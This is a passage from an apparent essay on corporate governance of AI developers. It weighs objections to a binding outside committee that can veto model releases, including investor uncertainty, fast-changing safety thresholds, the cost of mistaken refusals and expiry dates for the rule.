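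OpenAI's 2023 crisis supports Weiss's point about informal power, though such power is less of a threat to a release veto than to outside control of a whole company. His point about knowledge applies fully to the draft and is the main reason to give the committee its own evaluator and direct access to staff. The two proposals are also compatible, since a legislature could require a committee and officials could then use Weiss's questions to check whether it had any influence.

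### Objections to a rigid rule

Weiss's concern about investment is reasonable, since an investor cannot easily price the risk that five strangers will hold back a company's best product. Investors bought about $94 billion of stock in Anthropic's public offering despite the warnings in its prospectus, which is some evidence that they will accept a good deal of such uncertainty. But they knew that no outside committee could make the company hold back a model. A young company with less impressive revenue might have to accept a lower price for its shares, or might find no buyers.

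Rules about AI also go out of date quickly. Anthropic changed its safety policy five times between February and July 2026. If its thresholds had been in its certificate, each change to them would have needed a board resolution and a stockholder vote. The draft therefore puts the thresholds in a separate list that the certificate can refer to. The company can add a danger to the list in a day, but needs the committee's agreement to remove one.

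The hardest objection to a binding rule is that it also preserves its drafters' mistakes. The committee might block a model that would have prevented more harm than it caused. The damage is then usually a delay, which the committee can end by changing its mind, whereas a company may be unable to undo a bad release. That is a good reason to err on the side of caution, though it weakens the longer a refusal lasts. The committee might also hold back a careful company while a careless one releases something similar. A veto may then protect nobody, so the committee should be free to consider what competitors have already released, but not obliged to follow them.

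The founders could also have the rule expire on a set date, for example ten years after adoption, unless the committee and a majority of stockholders renew it. The committee and stockholders would then have to reconsider a design that may no longer suit the technology. The drawback is that impatient investors would know exactly how long they had to wait for the rule to expire.
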